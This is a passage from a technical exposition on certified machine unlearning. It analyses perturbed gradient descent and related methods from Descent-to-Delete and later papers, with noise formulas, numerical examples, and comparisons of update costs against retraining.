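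Suppose L = 1, m = 0.1, M = 1 and n = 10,000, so that s = 0.004. With one gradient step per request, q is 0.818 and the error bound rises from 0.0033 after training to 0.016 after ten requests, but never exceeds 0.018. With 20 steps, q is 0.018 and the error bound never exceeds 0.000074. More than 98% of that limit comes from the latest request, because the update has shrunk the errors from all earlier ones by a factor of at least 55. With 20 steps, an unlimited number of requests therefore requires hardly more noise than a single request.

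### Choosing the noise

An operator who retrained on the current data would also end up slightly off the optimum, by at most qs. The updated and the retrained model, both without noise, are therefore at most qs + qs/(1 − q) apart. Neel and colleagues round this up to

Δ = (8L/(mn)) · γ^I/(1 − γ^I).

Both models receive Gaussian noise with the same σ before release, so the Gaussian lemma applies. Setting ε = Δ²/(2σ²) + (Δ/σ)√(2 log(1/δ)) and solving this quadratic equation for Δ/σ gives

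Δ/σ = √(2 log(1/δ) + 2ε) − √(2 log(1/δ)).

The required noise is therefore

σ = 4√2 · L γ^I / [ mn (1 − γ^I) (√(log(1/δ) + ε) − √log(1/δ)) ].

With this σ, each released model is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from the one that the operator would have released after retraining.

The noise also determines the accuracy. The squared distance between the released model and the optimum averages at most eᵢ² + dσ², and the noise term dσ² is by far the larger. By smoothness, the average excess risk is then at most about (M/2)dσ². When ε is small compared with log(1/δ), the difference of square roots in the formula for σ is close to ε/(2√log(1/δ)), and the bound becomes roughly

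64 M L² d log(1/δ) γ^(2I) / (m² ε² n² (1 − γ^I)²).

For a fixed loss and a fixed δ, this is of order dγ^(2I)/(ε²n²). Doubling the dataset cuts it to a quarter, and each additional gradient step multiplies it by about γ².

The smoothness argument applies only when the optimum lies inside the region, so that the gradient at the optimum is zero. If the optimum is on the boundary, the loss can rise in proportion to the distance from it rather than the square of that distance. The published proof does not address this case. Ridge penalties usually keep the optimum inside a reasonably large region, so this restriction seems minor.

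Neither the error nor the number of steps depends on i. If the dataset's size stays stable, every update takes about nI gradient computations, so the algorithm more than meets the definition of strong unlearning.

### A numerical example

We keep L = 1, m = 0.1, M = 1 and n = 10,000, and give the model d = 100 parameters. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the difference of square roots is 3.5374 − 3.3931 ≈ 0.1443. With I = 20 steps per update, γ^I is 0.0181, the gap Δ is at most 1.5×10⁻⁴ and σ is 7.2×10⁻⁴. With I = 40, γ^I falls to 0.00033, the bound on Δ to 2.6×10⁻⁶ and σ to 1.3×10⁻⁵. In both cases σ is about five times the bound on Δ.

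The table gives the bound (M/2)dσ² on the average excess risk for several choices of I and ε.

| Steps per update | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.0073 | 0.0019 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 1.0×10⁻⁴ | 2.6×10⁻⁵ |
| 40 | 7.9×10⁻⁷ | 3.2×10⁻⁸ | 8.2×10⁻⁹ |

Going from ε = 1 to ε = 0.1 multiplies the bound by 96. An operator who updates with 20 steps can accept this loss of accuracy or make up for it with 12 more steps, which take 120,000 gradient computations. Adding steps is an efficient way to recover accuracy, because accuracy improves exponentially with the number of steps and only quadratically with ε. About six more steps reduce the excess risk tenfold.

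These are averages, whereas Theorem 3.1 bounds the excess risk of each release with probability 1 − β. Its bound has an extra factor of log²(d/β), which comes from a generous estimate of the length of a Gaussian vector. For β = 0.05, ε = 1 and 20 steps, this estimate gives an excess risk of 0.0036. Using the actual distribution of the length of a 100-dimensional Gaussian vector gives 3.3×10⁻⁵, roughly a hundred times less.

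The constant 8 in Δ is also conservative. Heinzler and colleagues analyse a single deletion that starts from the exact optimum, and their gap is only γ^I · L/(mn), where n now counts the remaining records. Their formula gives 10 steps for the σ at which Theorem 3.1 requires 20. The 8 is a product of three factors of two. One comes from the looser bound on how far a deletion moves the optimum and is unnecessary. Another allows for the loss of half the dataset. The third allows the retrained model to miss the optimum in the opposite direction from the updated model, and a longer training run would remove most of it.

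Heinzler and colleagues also cover requests that delete several records at once, which can move the optimum in proportion to the number of records. Deleting 100 records together therefore takes log(100)/log(1/γ) ≈ 23 more steps for the same noise. The operator needs 43 steps in total, compared with 2,000 for 100 separate updates of 20 steps each.

### How much computation the method saves

Full retraining needs no noise to remove a record. To match the accuracy of the noisy release, it only has to come within about √d · σ of the optimum. Starting from a distance of up to D, this takes

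log(D/(√d σ))/log(1/γ)

steps. Inserting the formula for σ turns this into I plus a second term, which Neel and colleagues give as log(εn/√d), leaving out constants and the division by log(1/γ). In the example, εn/√d is 1,000 and the second term is log(1,000)/0.2007 ≈ 34 steps.

The proven saving is only this additive logarithmic term. Retraining takes about 54 steps when an update takes 20, and about 74 when an update takes 40. The ratio of retraining steps to update steps therefore falls from 2.7 to 1.9, and it approaches 1 as the operator demands more accuracy. Stronger indistinguishability reduces the saving, to 23 steps at ε = 0.1, because the released model is noisier and retraining can match it sooner.

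The omitted constants matter at this scale. If the region has diameter D = 10, the full formula gives 37 steps for retraining against 20 for an update, and 57 against 40, so an update saves 17 steps in each case rather than 34. Most of the difference comes from the factor √log(1/δ) and the other constants in σ. The training run that Theorem 3.1 prescribes is longer still, at 63 steps for I = 20, because it has to bring the hidden model much closer to the optimum than accuracy alone would require. Comparing an update with this training run therefore overstates the saving.

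The method looks much better on large datasets with a modest accuracy target. With n = 1,000,000 and everything else unchanged, one gradient step per deletion gives σ ≈ 0.0018 and an average excess risk of at most 1.6×10⁻⁴. Retraining to that accuracy would take 32 steps, counting constants. The saving is still only logarithmic in n, but here it is 31 of the 32 steps, or 97% of the work.

### Where the proof uses its assumptions

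Both halves of the argument rely on strong convexity. Without it, a single deletion can move the optimum any distance. For example, if we fit logistic regression without a penalty to 10,000 records that all have the input x = 1, 9,999 with the label +1 and one with the label −1, the best θ gives the label +1 a probability of 0.9999, so θ is about 9.2. After we delete the one negative record, a larger θ is always better, and the optimum jumps to the edge of the region. The bound 2L/(mn) fails in this case because it divides by m, which is 0 without strong convexity.

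The gradient steps are also no longer guaranteed to shrink the error. *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (2018) proves that for a smooth convex loss, a gradient step of size below 2/M never moves two points farther apart. But it may not bring them closer, because the curvature may be zero in some direction, which makes the factor 1 − ηh equal to 1. The recursion then becomes eᵢ ≤ eᵢ₋₁ + s, so the error bound grows linearly with the number of requests even if s is finite. Gradient descent still reduces the loss, and the bound in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* falls as 1/k after k steps. But on a flat loss surface, two models can have almost the same loss and very different parameters, and the noise has to hide the difference in parameters. Adding a ridge penalty restores the curvature but reduces accuracy somewhat.

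The theorem's m is the worst-case curvature over all datasets, and m = 0 would require infinite noise. But the loss may still be curved on the actual data. Heinzler and colleagues point out that an updated and a retrained model share the same remaining data, so the operator can set the noise according to the curvature of the loss on those data. They tested this on MNIST digits, projected at random to between 15 and 50 dimensions. With small ridge penalties, noise based on the worst case often left the classifier close to random guessing, while noise based on the actual curvature could bring it near the accuracy of retraining. This approach failed when the loss was nearly flat on the actual data too. With 50 dimensions, a squared-error loss and a small penalty, even 1,000 steps per update were not enough. Noise set this way depends on the remaining records, so its level may reveal something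 about them, which the unlearning guarantee doesn't rule out.

The contraction lemma also relies on full gradients. At the optimum, the gradients of all the records cancel, but those of a random batch generally don't, so a step based on a batch moves the model off the optimum even if it starts there. Mu and Klabjan (2025), in *Descend or Rewind?*, analyse this stochastic version for strongly convex losses. Their bound on the distance to the retrained model has one term that shrinks exponentially with the number of steps and another that is proportional to the step size and doesn't shrink with more steps. Smaller steps reduce the second term but slow the contraction. The second term disappears only if the gradient noise vanishes at the optimum, as it does when the model fits every record perfectly.

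Since the distance is now random, Mu and Klabjan can bound it only on average. Converting that bound into a guarantee that fails with probability δ multiplies the noise by a further 1/√δ, which is 316 for δ = 10⁻⁵. At the contraction rate of the example, an operator would need about 29 more steps to compensate, and the floor limits how much extra steps can reduce the noise. Each step on a batch of 100 records takes a hundredth of the computation of a full gradient step on 10,000, so using batches may still be worthwhile, but Theorem 3.1 does not guarantee it.

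The last line of the sensitivity proof uses the Lipschitz condition to limit the influence of the deleted record. Squared error on unbounded data violates this condition. If 9,999 numbers are zero and one is a million, the average, which minimizes squared error, is 100, and deleting the outlier moves it to 0. No noise level fixed in advance could hide every such deletion. The condition is also why the theorem needs a bounded region. The gradient of a strongly convex loss grows by at least m per unit of distance, so it exceeds any limit L somewhere in an unbounded space.

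Mu and Klabjan replace the Lipschitz condition with weaker limits on the size of the random gradients and on the loss at the starting point. They can still certify the deletion of a small enough share of the data, but how much computation this saves over retraining then depends on where training starts. If it starts close enough to the new optimum, retraining may take no longer than unlearning. Neel and colleagues' comparison also depends on the starting point, though less strongly, because it assumes that retraining may start as far as D from the optimum. In the example, D = 10, but a retraining run that started only 0.4 away would reach the accuracy of the 20-step release in about 20 steps, so unlearning would no longer save any steps.

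## Weaker assumptions and the price of strong guarantees

For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, Neel and colleagues add the ridge penalty (m/2)‖θ‖² to every record's loss and run perturbed gradient descent on the sum. The operator chooses m here, whereas in Theorem 3.1 it was a property of the loss. A larger m reduces the noise but moves the model further from the parameters that minimize the original loss.

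### What the penalty does

In the earlier example of 10,000 records with a single negative label, deleting that record moved the unpenalized optimum from 9.2 to the edge of the region. With m = 0.01, the deletion moves the optimum only from 3.357 to 3.359. But the penalty also lowers the predicted probability of a positive label from 0.9999 to 0.966 and raises the average loss from 0.001 to 0.035. With m = 0.1, the deletion moves the optimum by just 0.0004, but the predicted probability falls to 0.84.

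The loss of accuracy has a simple bound. Let θ\* minimize the average loss F, and let θᵣ minimize F plus the penalty. Then

F(θᵣ) + (m/2)‖θᵣ‖² ≤ F(θ\*) + (m/2)‖θ\*‖²,

so F(θᵣ) exceeds the minimum of F by at most (m/2)‖θ\*‖². If the region has diameter D and contains the origin, this bias is at most mD²/2.

The penalty also limits how far the optimum can lie from the origin. *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) uses the same penalty to extend its algorithm to convex losses, and shows that the penalized optimum is at most L/m from the origin. At that point the penalty's gradient, mθ, cancels the gradient of the original loss, whose length is at most L. The operator can therefore work in a bounded region, but the bias still depends on the length of θ\*.

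The effect on the noise follows from Theorem 3.1. With smoothness M + m instead of M, the contraction factor γ becomes M/(M + 2m). With M = 1 and m = 0.025, a step is guaranteed to remove only about 5% of the error. After I steps per request, the factor that determines the accumulated error is

γ^I/(1 − γ^I) = 1/((1 + 2m/M)^I − 1) ≤ M/(2mI).

The penalty therefore affects the noise in two ways. A deletion moves the optimum by a distance proportional to 1/m, and slow contraction contributes another factor of 1/m. The standard deviation of the noise is then of order 1/m², and the resulting excess risk is of order 1/m⁴. If we treat L, M, D and the logarithms as constants, the total error on the original loss is of order

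d/(m⁴ε²n²I²) + m.

Halving m halves the bias but multiplies the noise term by 16. The two terms are equal at m = (√d/(εnI))^(2/5), which gives an error of the same order (Theorem 3.4). Neither the error nor the number of steps depends on how many requests came before, so the algorithm is strong.

The guarantee is much weaker than the one for strongly convex losses in Theorem 3.1. Doubling either the dataset size or the number of steps reduces the error bound by about 24%. In Theorem 3.1, doubling the dataset size reduces the bound by 75%, and the bound falls exponentially with the number of steps.

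### Constant or growing computation

Theorem 3.5 gives a weak algorithm that takes i²·I steps at request i. Its proof bounds the hidden model's distance from the penalized optimum by a multiple of

i·γ^(i²I) ≤ i·√(M/(m·i²I)) = √(M/(mI)).

The growing number of steps cancels the factor i. The noise term is now of order d/(m³ε²n²I), which allows a smaller penalty, m = (√d/(εn√I))^(1/2). The error is again of the same order as m, so it falls as n^(−1/2), slightly faster than the strong algorithm's n^(−2/5).

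The numerical comparison uses n = 10,000, d = 100, ε = 1 and I = 10. All figures leave out constants, so they indicate orders of magnitude rather than guaranteed losses. The table also includes the strong algorithm with 24 steps per request and retraining to the weak algorithm's accuracy, which takes about 56 steps by Neel and colleagues' formula. Each step takes about 10,000 gradient computations.

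| | Strong, 10 steps | Weak, 10·i² steps | Strong, 24 steps | Retraining, 56 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error after any number of requests | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Total steps after 10 requests | 100 | 3,850 | 240 | 560 |
| Total steps after 100 requests | 1,000 | 3.4 million | 2,400 | 5,600 |
| Total steps after 1,000 requests | 10,000 | 3.3 billion | 24,000 | 56,000 |

The weak algorithm has 29% lower error than the strong one at 10 steps, but after 1,000 requests it has used more than 300,000 times as much computation. From the third request on, retraining is faster than the weak algorithm. The strong algorithm reaches the same accuracy with 24 steps per request, while the weak one already takes 40 at the second.

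The growth in computation is unnecessary. If the operator keeps the weak algorithm's penalty but takes a fixed number of steps T at every request, the geometric series limits the accumulated error to a multiple of M/(2mT). The ratio M/(2mT) is at most √(M/(mI)) once T reaches ½√(MI/m), and the same noise and accuracy guarantee then apply. In the example, with M = 1, this takes 12 steps per request, half as many as the looser estimate in Theorem 3.4 suggests. The required T grows roughly as the fourth root of n but not with the number of requests. Theorem 3.5 improves the error bound for a given amount of computation at the first request, but there seems to be no reason to run the algorithm in its weak form.

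Remark 3.6 in *Descent-to-Delete* extends the weak result to i^(2ξ)·I steps for any constant ξ ≥ 1, with an error of order

(d/(ε²n²I^(1/ξ)))^(ξ/(3ξ+1)).

Theorem 3.5 is the case ξ = 1. With ξ = 2, the number of steps grows as i⁴ and the error in the example falls from 0.018 to 0.014. No value of ξ brings it below 0.010. The argument also works for ξ between ½ and 1, which covers the range between Theorems 3.4 and 3.5. At ξ = ½ it gives the same error as Theorem 3.4 but requires i·I steps instead of I.

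Retraining is also more competitive here than it is for strongly convex losses. It takes about 40 steps to match the strong algorithm's error of 0.025, while an update takes 10. At I = 100, both take 100 steps to reach an error of 0.010, and for larger I retraining is faster. In general, updating stops being faster than retraining once an update takes about (εn/√d)^(2/3) steps. With a million records this is about 2,150 steps, at an error of 0.0005, so updating can save much more computation on large datasets.

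### Other ways to handle flat losses

A small penalty makes gradient descent slow, so a faster optimizer could help. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) notes that accelerated gradient descent, which uses momentum from earlier steps, needs a number of steps that grows with the square root of the ratio of smoothness to strong convexity, rather than with the ratio itself. At m = 0.018 and M = 1, the ratio is about 57 and its square root is about 7.5.

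Doikov and Koloskova compare gradient and Newton steps for a single deletion request. The gradient method needs a number of steps proportional to 1/m, apart from a logarithm. Their Newton method, which uses a norm adapted to the data, needs on the order of √(ap/m) steps plus a logarithm, where a is the share of data deleted and p measures how badly the original model predicts those data. Deleting a small share therefore takes few Newton steps even with a weak penalty, but each step requires solving a system of equations.

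Mu and Klabjan avoid the penalty by rewinding. The operator returns to a checkpoint from the original training run and repeats the later steps on the remaining data. With a convex loss, the original run and a run without k of the n records drift apart by at most 2ηGk/n per step on average, where η is the step size and G the largest gradient length. If the checkpoint comes after 50 steps, with η = G = 1, n = 10,000 and one deleted record, the distance is at most 0.01. Rewinding to an earlier checkpoint reduces the distance but saves less computation. The bound grows with k, so an operator who kept returning to the same checkpoint would need more noise as deletions added up.

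*Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability* (Ullah, Mai and colleagues, 2021) achieves exact unlearning for convex losses. The method trains with noisy stochastic gradient descent, designed so that changing one record barely changes the distribution of the results. A coupling between the old run and a hypothetical new one lets the operator reuse most earlier results while matching the distribution that retraining would give.

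Work on long sequences of deletion requests still often uses regularization penalties. Benarroch and colleagues, who also keep the error bounded, assume strong convexity and include a fixed regularization term in the training objective.

### Training on parts of the data

Neel and colleagues' other algorithm, distributed descent, needs stronger assumptions to get more steps from the same computation. Besides strong convexity, it requires the matrix of second derivatives to be bounded and to change smoothly. The operator draws a bootstrap sample of B records, picked at random with replacement, and splits it into K = √B equal parts. Gradient descent then trains a separate model on each part, and the operator publishes the average of these models plus noise.

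With n = B = 10,000, there are 100 parts of 100 records. Each record appears in the sample once on average, so a deletion usually affects one part or none. One gradient step on the full dataset takes as much computation as 100 steps on a single part.

The accuracy guarantee comes from *Communication-Efficient Algorithms for Statistical Optimization* (Zhang, Duchi and Wainwright, 2012). Averaging cancels much of the random error in the separate models but not the bias they share, which is of order K/B. The mean squared distance from the optimum is therefore of order 1/B + (K/B)². With up to √B parts, this matches the rate of training on the whole sample.

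The assumption about second derivatives keeps the shared bias small. Zhang and colleagues construct a loss that curves twice as much on one side of its minimum as on the other. Random errors push the trained models further towards the flatter side than towards the steeper one, so averaging more models doesn't remove the bias.

Theorem 4.5 sets B = n^ξ with ξ between 1 and 4/3. Apart from constants and logarithms, its error is

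dγ^(2I·n^((4−3ξ)/2))/(ε²n²) + 1/n^ξ.

The first term comes from the release noise. At ξ = 1, the method takes √n times as many steps on each affected part as the basic method takes on the full dataset. The second term comes from sampling and averaging, and more steps can't reduce it. A larger ξ lowers this term but also reduces the number of extra steps, which reaches zero at ξ = 4/3. Because Zhang and colleagues' bound holds only on average, the operator maintains several independent copies and publishes the one with the lowest loss. Six copies are enough for β = 0.05.

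### Reservoir sampling after a request

Reservoir sampling keeps a random sample up to date as the data change. Neel and colleagues extend a version that samples with replacement so that it also handles deletions. When a record is deleted, the operator replaces each of its copies in the sample with a random draw from the remaining data. When a record is added, it replaces the entry at each position in the sample with probability 1/n, where n is the new size of the dataset.

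Suppose the dataset is {*a*, *b*, *c*} and the operator deletes *c*. Before the deletion, a given position in the sample held *a* with probability 1/3 and *c* with probability 1/3. If it held *c*, the replacement is *a* with probability 1/2. The position now holds *a* with probability 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, as in a fresh sample from {*a*, *b*}.

Both guarantees depend on keeping this distribution. Zhang and colleagues' accuracy bound assumes independent draws from the current data. The unlearning proof compares the updated models with those retrained on the same sample. This comparison is valid only if updating and retraining produce samples with the same distribution. If the operator inserted each new record once, that record would always be in the sample, whereas a fresh bootstrap sample of size n omits it about 37% of the time.

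The sample keeps the right distribution only if the requests don't depend on it. Imagine a sample of one record from {a, b, c}, and a person who can tell from the published model which record was drawn. This person asks to delete a if the sample contains b, and b otherwise. Whenever the request is for a, the sample contains b, and reservoir sampling leaves it there. Retraining on {b, c} would choose b only half the time. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) explains that guarantees relying on randomness drawn during training generally fail for such requests. The basic method doesn't have this problem because it draws its noise after each request.

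### When distributed descent is better

Distributed descent has an advantage when the noise in the basic method causes more error than sampling does. This happens in high dimensions, because the noise term grows with d. Comparing the errors in Theorems 3.1 and 4.5 gives the condition that d be at least of order

ε²n^(2−ξ)/(γ^(2I) − γ^(2I·n^((4−3ξ)/2))).

Remark 4.6 omits the factors of 2 in the exponents of this condition. For n = 10,000, ε = 1, γ = 0.818, I = 1 and ξ = 1, the threshold is about 15,000 parameters. It falls to 2,700 at ξ = 1.2, which balances the two terms better. Requiring ε = 0.1 instead of 1 divides the threshold by 100, because the basic method then needs much more noise. With I = 10 and ξ = 1, the threshold rises to about 550,000, because the basic method has already removed most of its error.

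These thresholds ignore large constants. Theorem 4.5 multiplies the computation for request i by 10 log(2i/δ) to cover the rare cases in which a record appears many times in the sample. For δ = 10⁻⁵, this factor is already 122 at the first request, which outweighs the hundredfold gain in steps at n = 10,000. The several copies also add computation. The sampling error contains a term proportional to log d/(m⁴B). With m = 0.1, the factor 1/m⁴ is 10,000, so at B = 10,000 it cancels the benefit of the sample size. The method therefore needs far more data than the basic one, and adding a small penalty would be a poor way to extend it to losses that are not strongly convex.

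Neel and colleagues call the algorithm strong and say its computation grows as log i. Taken literally, the formula in Theorem 4.5 grows as (log i)², slightly faster than their definition allows. When ξ = 1, a factor of 1/√n makes the extra logarithm negligible for any realistic number of requests.

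## Whether the operator may keep a hidden state

In perturbed gradient descent, the public sees only noisy models, but the operator has to keep the noiseless model, θ̂ᵢ, because each update starts from it. Theorem 3.1 guarantees nothing about this hidden model. A hacker or dishonest employee who obtains it can search it for traces of deleted records without noise obscuring them.

If the records are 2, 4, 6 and 8 and the loss is ½(θ − x)², the optimum is their average, 5. With a step size of ½, each gradient step halves the distance to the optimum. If the operator deletes the 8 and takes three steps from 5 towards the new average of 4, the hidden model ends at 4.125. Someone who knows the remaining records and the number of steps can work backwards from 4.125 to the deleted record. The distance of 0.125 must have been 1 before the three steps, so the old average was 5, the four records added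 up to 20, and the missing one was 8.

### Perfect unlearning

Neel and colleagues call an unlearning algorithm perfect if it does without such a model. Write A for training, R for the update and P for the publishing function, which adds the noise. Ordinary (ε, δ)-unlearning requires that

P(R(Dᵢ₋₁, uᵢ, θ̂ᵢ₋₁)) and P(A(Dᵢ))

are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable for every dataset, every sequence of requests u₁, u₂, … and every step i. Perfect unlearning requires the same with the published model θ̃ᵢ₋₁ in place of the hidden θ̂ᵢ₋₁. The operator then stores only the remaining data and a model that is already public, so a break-in reveals no further model. Differential privacy has a similar strengthening, called pan-privacy, which extends the guarantee to an algorithm's internal state.

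Storing extra quantities isn't a problem in itself. The intermediate results that Ginart and colleagues' k-means algorithm stores look, after each deletion, as they would after retraining. By contrast, the method in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) computes one vector per record during training, which estimates how the final model would change without that record. The operator deletes a record by adding its vector to the model, which takes milliseconds. For 10,000 records and 100 parameters, the operator stores a million numbers. The vectors of the remaining records also come from a training run that included the deleted ones. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* takes every Newton step from the original model, so the operator has to keep that model, which was trained on all the records deleted since.

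*System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) defines its guarantee on the "state of system", meaning everything the system stores after an update, including hidden models. The definition also lets the operator benefit from storing little, because it drops the standard definition's assumption that the attacker knows every remaining record.

Neel and colleagues defend the hidden state by arguing that it requires more trust in the operator's security but is a separate matter from privacy. They add that the published models are (ε, δ)-differentially private, so nobody can tell from a few releases whether a record was in the data. The noise in Theorem 3.1 does not ensure this. Each extra gradient step reduces the noise but not the distance a deletion can move the optimum. In the earlier example with L = 1, m = 0.1, M = 1, n = 10,000 and 20 steps per update, a deletion can move the optimum by 0.001,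 while σ is only 0.00072. The Gaussian lemma then gives ε ≈ 7.6 instead of 1, and with 40 steps it gives ε > 3,000. An operator who also wants differential privacy has to add more noise.

### How the update absorbs its own noise

Theorem 3.2 in *Descent-to-Delete* shows that perturbed gradient descent can also achieve perfect unlearning if each update takes enough steps. With a hidden state, the noiseless model's distance from the optimum obeyed eᵢ ≤ q(eᵢ₋₁ + s), where s is the furthest that one request can move the optimum and q = γ^I. Without a hidden state, the update starts from a model that still contains the last release noise Zᵢ₋₁, and the inequality becomes

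eᵢ ≤ q(eᵢ₋₁ + s + ‖Zᵢ₋₁‖).

This makes the choice of noise circular, because the noise has to hide the gap between the updated and the retrained model, and part of that gap is now old noise. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ must be about five times the gap. With d = 100 parameters, the noise vector is about √d · σ = 10σ long, or 50 times the gap. An update therefore has to shrink the old noise by more than a factor of 50. Otherwise no σ is large enough, because raising σ also widens the gap. At γ = 9/11 this alone takes 20 steps, and in general the number of steps required is of order log(√d/ε)/log(1/γ).

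The theorem uses more cautious constants. It requires

I ≥ log( √(2d) / [(1 − γ)(√(2 log(2/δ) + ε) − √(2 log(2/δ)))] ) / log(1/γ),

and the i-th update takes

Tᵢ = I + log(log(4di/δ))/log(1/γ)

steps. For γ = 9/11, d = 100, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the first formula gives I ≥ 33.2. The second adds 14.3 steps at the first request and 17.2 at the millionth, so the total rises from 48 to 51 after rounding up. Requiring ε = 0.1 adds about 11 steps, and having 10,000 parameters instead of 100 adds about 13.

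The double logarithm comes from the risk of an unusually long noise vector. At request i, the proof uses a tail bound to show that, except with probability δ/2, none of i noise vectors is longer than σ√(2d) · log(4di/δ). The extra steps cancel the logarithm in this bound by shrinking the distance by the same factor. Since log log i grows more slowly than log i, the algorithm is strong.

The growth seems avoidable, because by request i the noise vector from j releases ago has shrunk by a factor of q^j. The proof could assign that vector a failure probability of δ/2^(j+1). These probabilities add up to at most δ/2, and the permitted lengths grow only like √j, so the sum of the lengths after shrinking has a limit that doesn't depend on i. With a standard estimate for the length of a Gaussian vector, about 25 steps are then enough at every request in the example. The noise is about twice what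 the hidden-state method needs with the same number of steps.

Theorem 3.2 as stated gives little or no saving over retraining on a dataset of this size. With n = 10,000 and the smallest permitted I, it sets σ at 1.07×10⁻⁴. The hidden-state method reaches that noise level with 30 steps. Retraining from a distance of D = 10 reaches the same accuracy in 46 steps, two fewer than the first perfect update takes. The saving is larger with a million records, because σ falls by a factor of 100 and retraining then takes 69 steps, while the number of update steps stays the same.

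*Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) gives the number of steps saved at the i-th request as order log(εn/√d) with a hidden state and order log(εn/(√d log²(id))) without one. Ignoring constants, the saving of 34 steps in the example shrinks to 19 at the first request and 5 at the millionth.

For losses that are not strongly convex, Neel and colleagues found no perfect algorithm with useful parameters and left the question open. The difficulty comes from the ridge penalty that made the hidden-state version work. With the earlier penalty of m = 0.025, each step removes less than 5% of the noise, so Theorem 3.2 requires 223 steps at the first request, compared with about 40 for retraining. A larger penalty would remove the noise faster but reduce accuracy.

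### One release or the whole sequence

All the guarantees so far treat each published model separately. A single-release guarantee says that, for every i, the i-th published model is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from the one that retraining would have produced at that point. A whole-sequence guarantee compares all T published models together,

(θ̃₁, …, θ̃_T),

with the T models that an operator would have published by retraining after every request and adding fresh noise each time. The distinction matters because anyone can save old releases. A perfect algorithm removes the hidden model from the operator's computer, but it doesn't remove the earlier published models from everyone else's.

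Suppose every updated model differs from its retrained counterpart by the same small vector of length Δ, and each release adds independent noise with standard deviation σ. An observer who averages the differences between the T releases and the retrained models reduces the noise's standard deviation to σ/√T, while the gap stays at Δ. σ has to grow by a factor of √T to restore the original protection.

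The general calculation is just as short. With a hidden state and requests fixed in advance, the noiseless models don't depend on the noise, so the T releases form one long Gaussian vector with dT coordinates. If each gap is at most Δ, the distance between the two long mean vectors is at most

√(Δ² + … + Δ²) = √T · Δ,

and the Gaussian lemma applies with √T · Δ in place of Δ. If the noise stays at the level that gives ε = 1 for one release, the lemma gives ε ≈ 11.9 for 100 releases.

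Extra gradient steps can pay for the larger factor. The noise in Theorem 3.1 is nearly proportional to γ^I, so the operator can keep σ unchanged by taking about

log T/(2 log(1/γ))

more steps per request, with equally accurate retraining runs as the reference. At γ = 9/11 this is 11 or 12 steps for 100 releases, 17 for 1,000 and 34 for a million. An update that took 20 steps for a single-release guarantee takes 37 or 38 for a guarantee over 1,000 releases.

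An operator who doesn't know T can make the gap at request k shrink in proportion to 1/k. The squared gaps then add up to less than 1.65 times the first one, so noise about 1.3 times the single-release level is enough for any number of requests. Shrinking the gap this way takes log k/log(1/γ) extra steps at request k, which is 34 at the thousandth request. Computation per request therefore grows logarithmically, which the definition of strong unlearning allows.

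Hiding one particular deleted record is easier than matching retraining in every release. If two operators' datasets differ only in that record and both delete it at the same request, they then take the same gradient steps on the same data, and each further request shrinks the distance between their hidden models by a factor of q. The squared distances form a geometric series, so their sum stays below a fixed limit however many models the operators publish after the deletion. In the strongly convex case with requests fixed in advance, the noise in Theorem 3.1 is already enough to cover this sum. Chourasia and Shah prove that an algorithm whose hidden models don't converge in this way can gradually leak a deleted record through its hidden state.

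A whole-sequence guarantee also protects records only as well as the sequence of retrained models does. If an operator publishes the exact sum of its records before and after a deletion, the difference is the deleted record, even though the second sum is a perfect retraining result. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, show that the remaining records can be at risk too. For certain tasks, an attacker who controls a few records and requests their deletion can reconstruct almost the entire dataset from perfectly retrained results. The number of records the attacker needs may grow arbitrarily slowly with the size of the dataset. More accurate unlearning does not prevent this attack, because the retrained results themselves reveal the data.

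### One, two or three Newton steps

To meet both stronger requirements, gradient descent needs a number of steps that depends on γ. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (Shang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) studies the same requirements for Newton steps, in models with nearly as many parameters p as records n, where p is a fixed fraction of n. The operator deletes up to a fixed fraction of the records, one at a time. The paper calls single-release guarantees "pointwise" and whole-sequence guarantees "pathwise".

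Their Newton step uses the gradient on all the remaining data, so it corrects earlier errors, unlike Guo and colleagues' step. It is computed with the conjugate gradient method, which avoids inverting the Hessian and only needs its products with vectors. After each step, the operator checks whether the gradient's length is at most μτ, where μ is the strong convexity of the total loss. If it is, the model lies within τ of the retrained one. The operator then adds Gaussian noise proportional to τ, or to τ√T for a whole-sequence guarantee, and publishes the result.

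The table gives the number of Newton steps per deletion that suffice with high probability. The other columns omit powers of log n. The added risk is the largest amount, over all T releases, by which the published model's expected loss on new data exceeds the exactly retrained model's.

| Hidden state | Guarantee | Newton steps | Tolerance τ | Noise per parameter | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
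| Yes | Single release | 1 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) | 1/n |
| Yes | Whole sequence | 2 | 1/n | √T/n | √T/n^(3/2) |
| No | Single release | 2 | 1/n | 1/n | n^(−3/2) |
| No | Whole sequence | 3 | 1/n | √T/n | √T/n^(3/2) |

The added risk approaches zero as n grows in all four cases, even when T is proportional to n. It is smaller in the third row than in the first because the third-row version takes two steps instead of one and can therefore use less noise, not because giving up the hidden state improves accuracy.

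These small numbers are surprising because a single deletion moves the optimum a long way here. The penalty applies to the total loss and stays fixed as n grows. In the earlier notation, mn is therefore constant, so the bound L/(mn) on the movement doesn't shrink with more data. In the standard analysis of Newton's method, a step roughly squares the error, which barely reduces an error near 1.

The improvement arises because, with Gaussian inputs, a deletion moves the parameters in a direction that spreads the change almost evenly among them. Each parameter therefore changes by only about n^(−1/2), and the curvature hardly changes along the way. The first Newton step leaves an error of order n^(−1/2), and the second squares it to order 1/n. Each step also multiplies the small error left by earlier deletions by a factor of order n^(−1/2) and adds a squared term, so old errors shrink toward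 zero.

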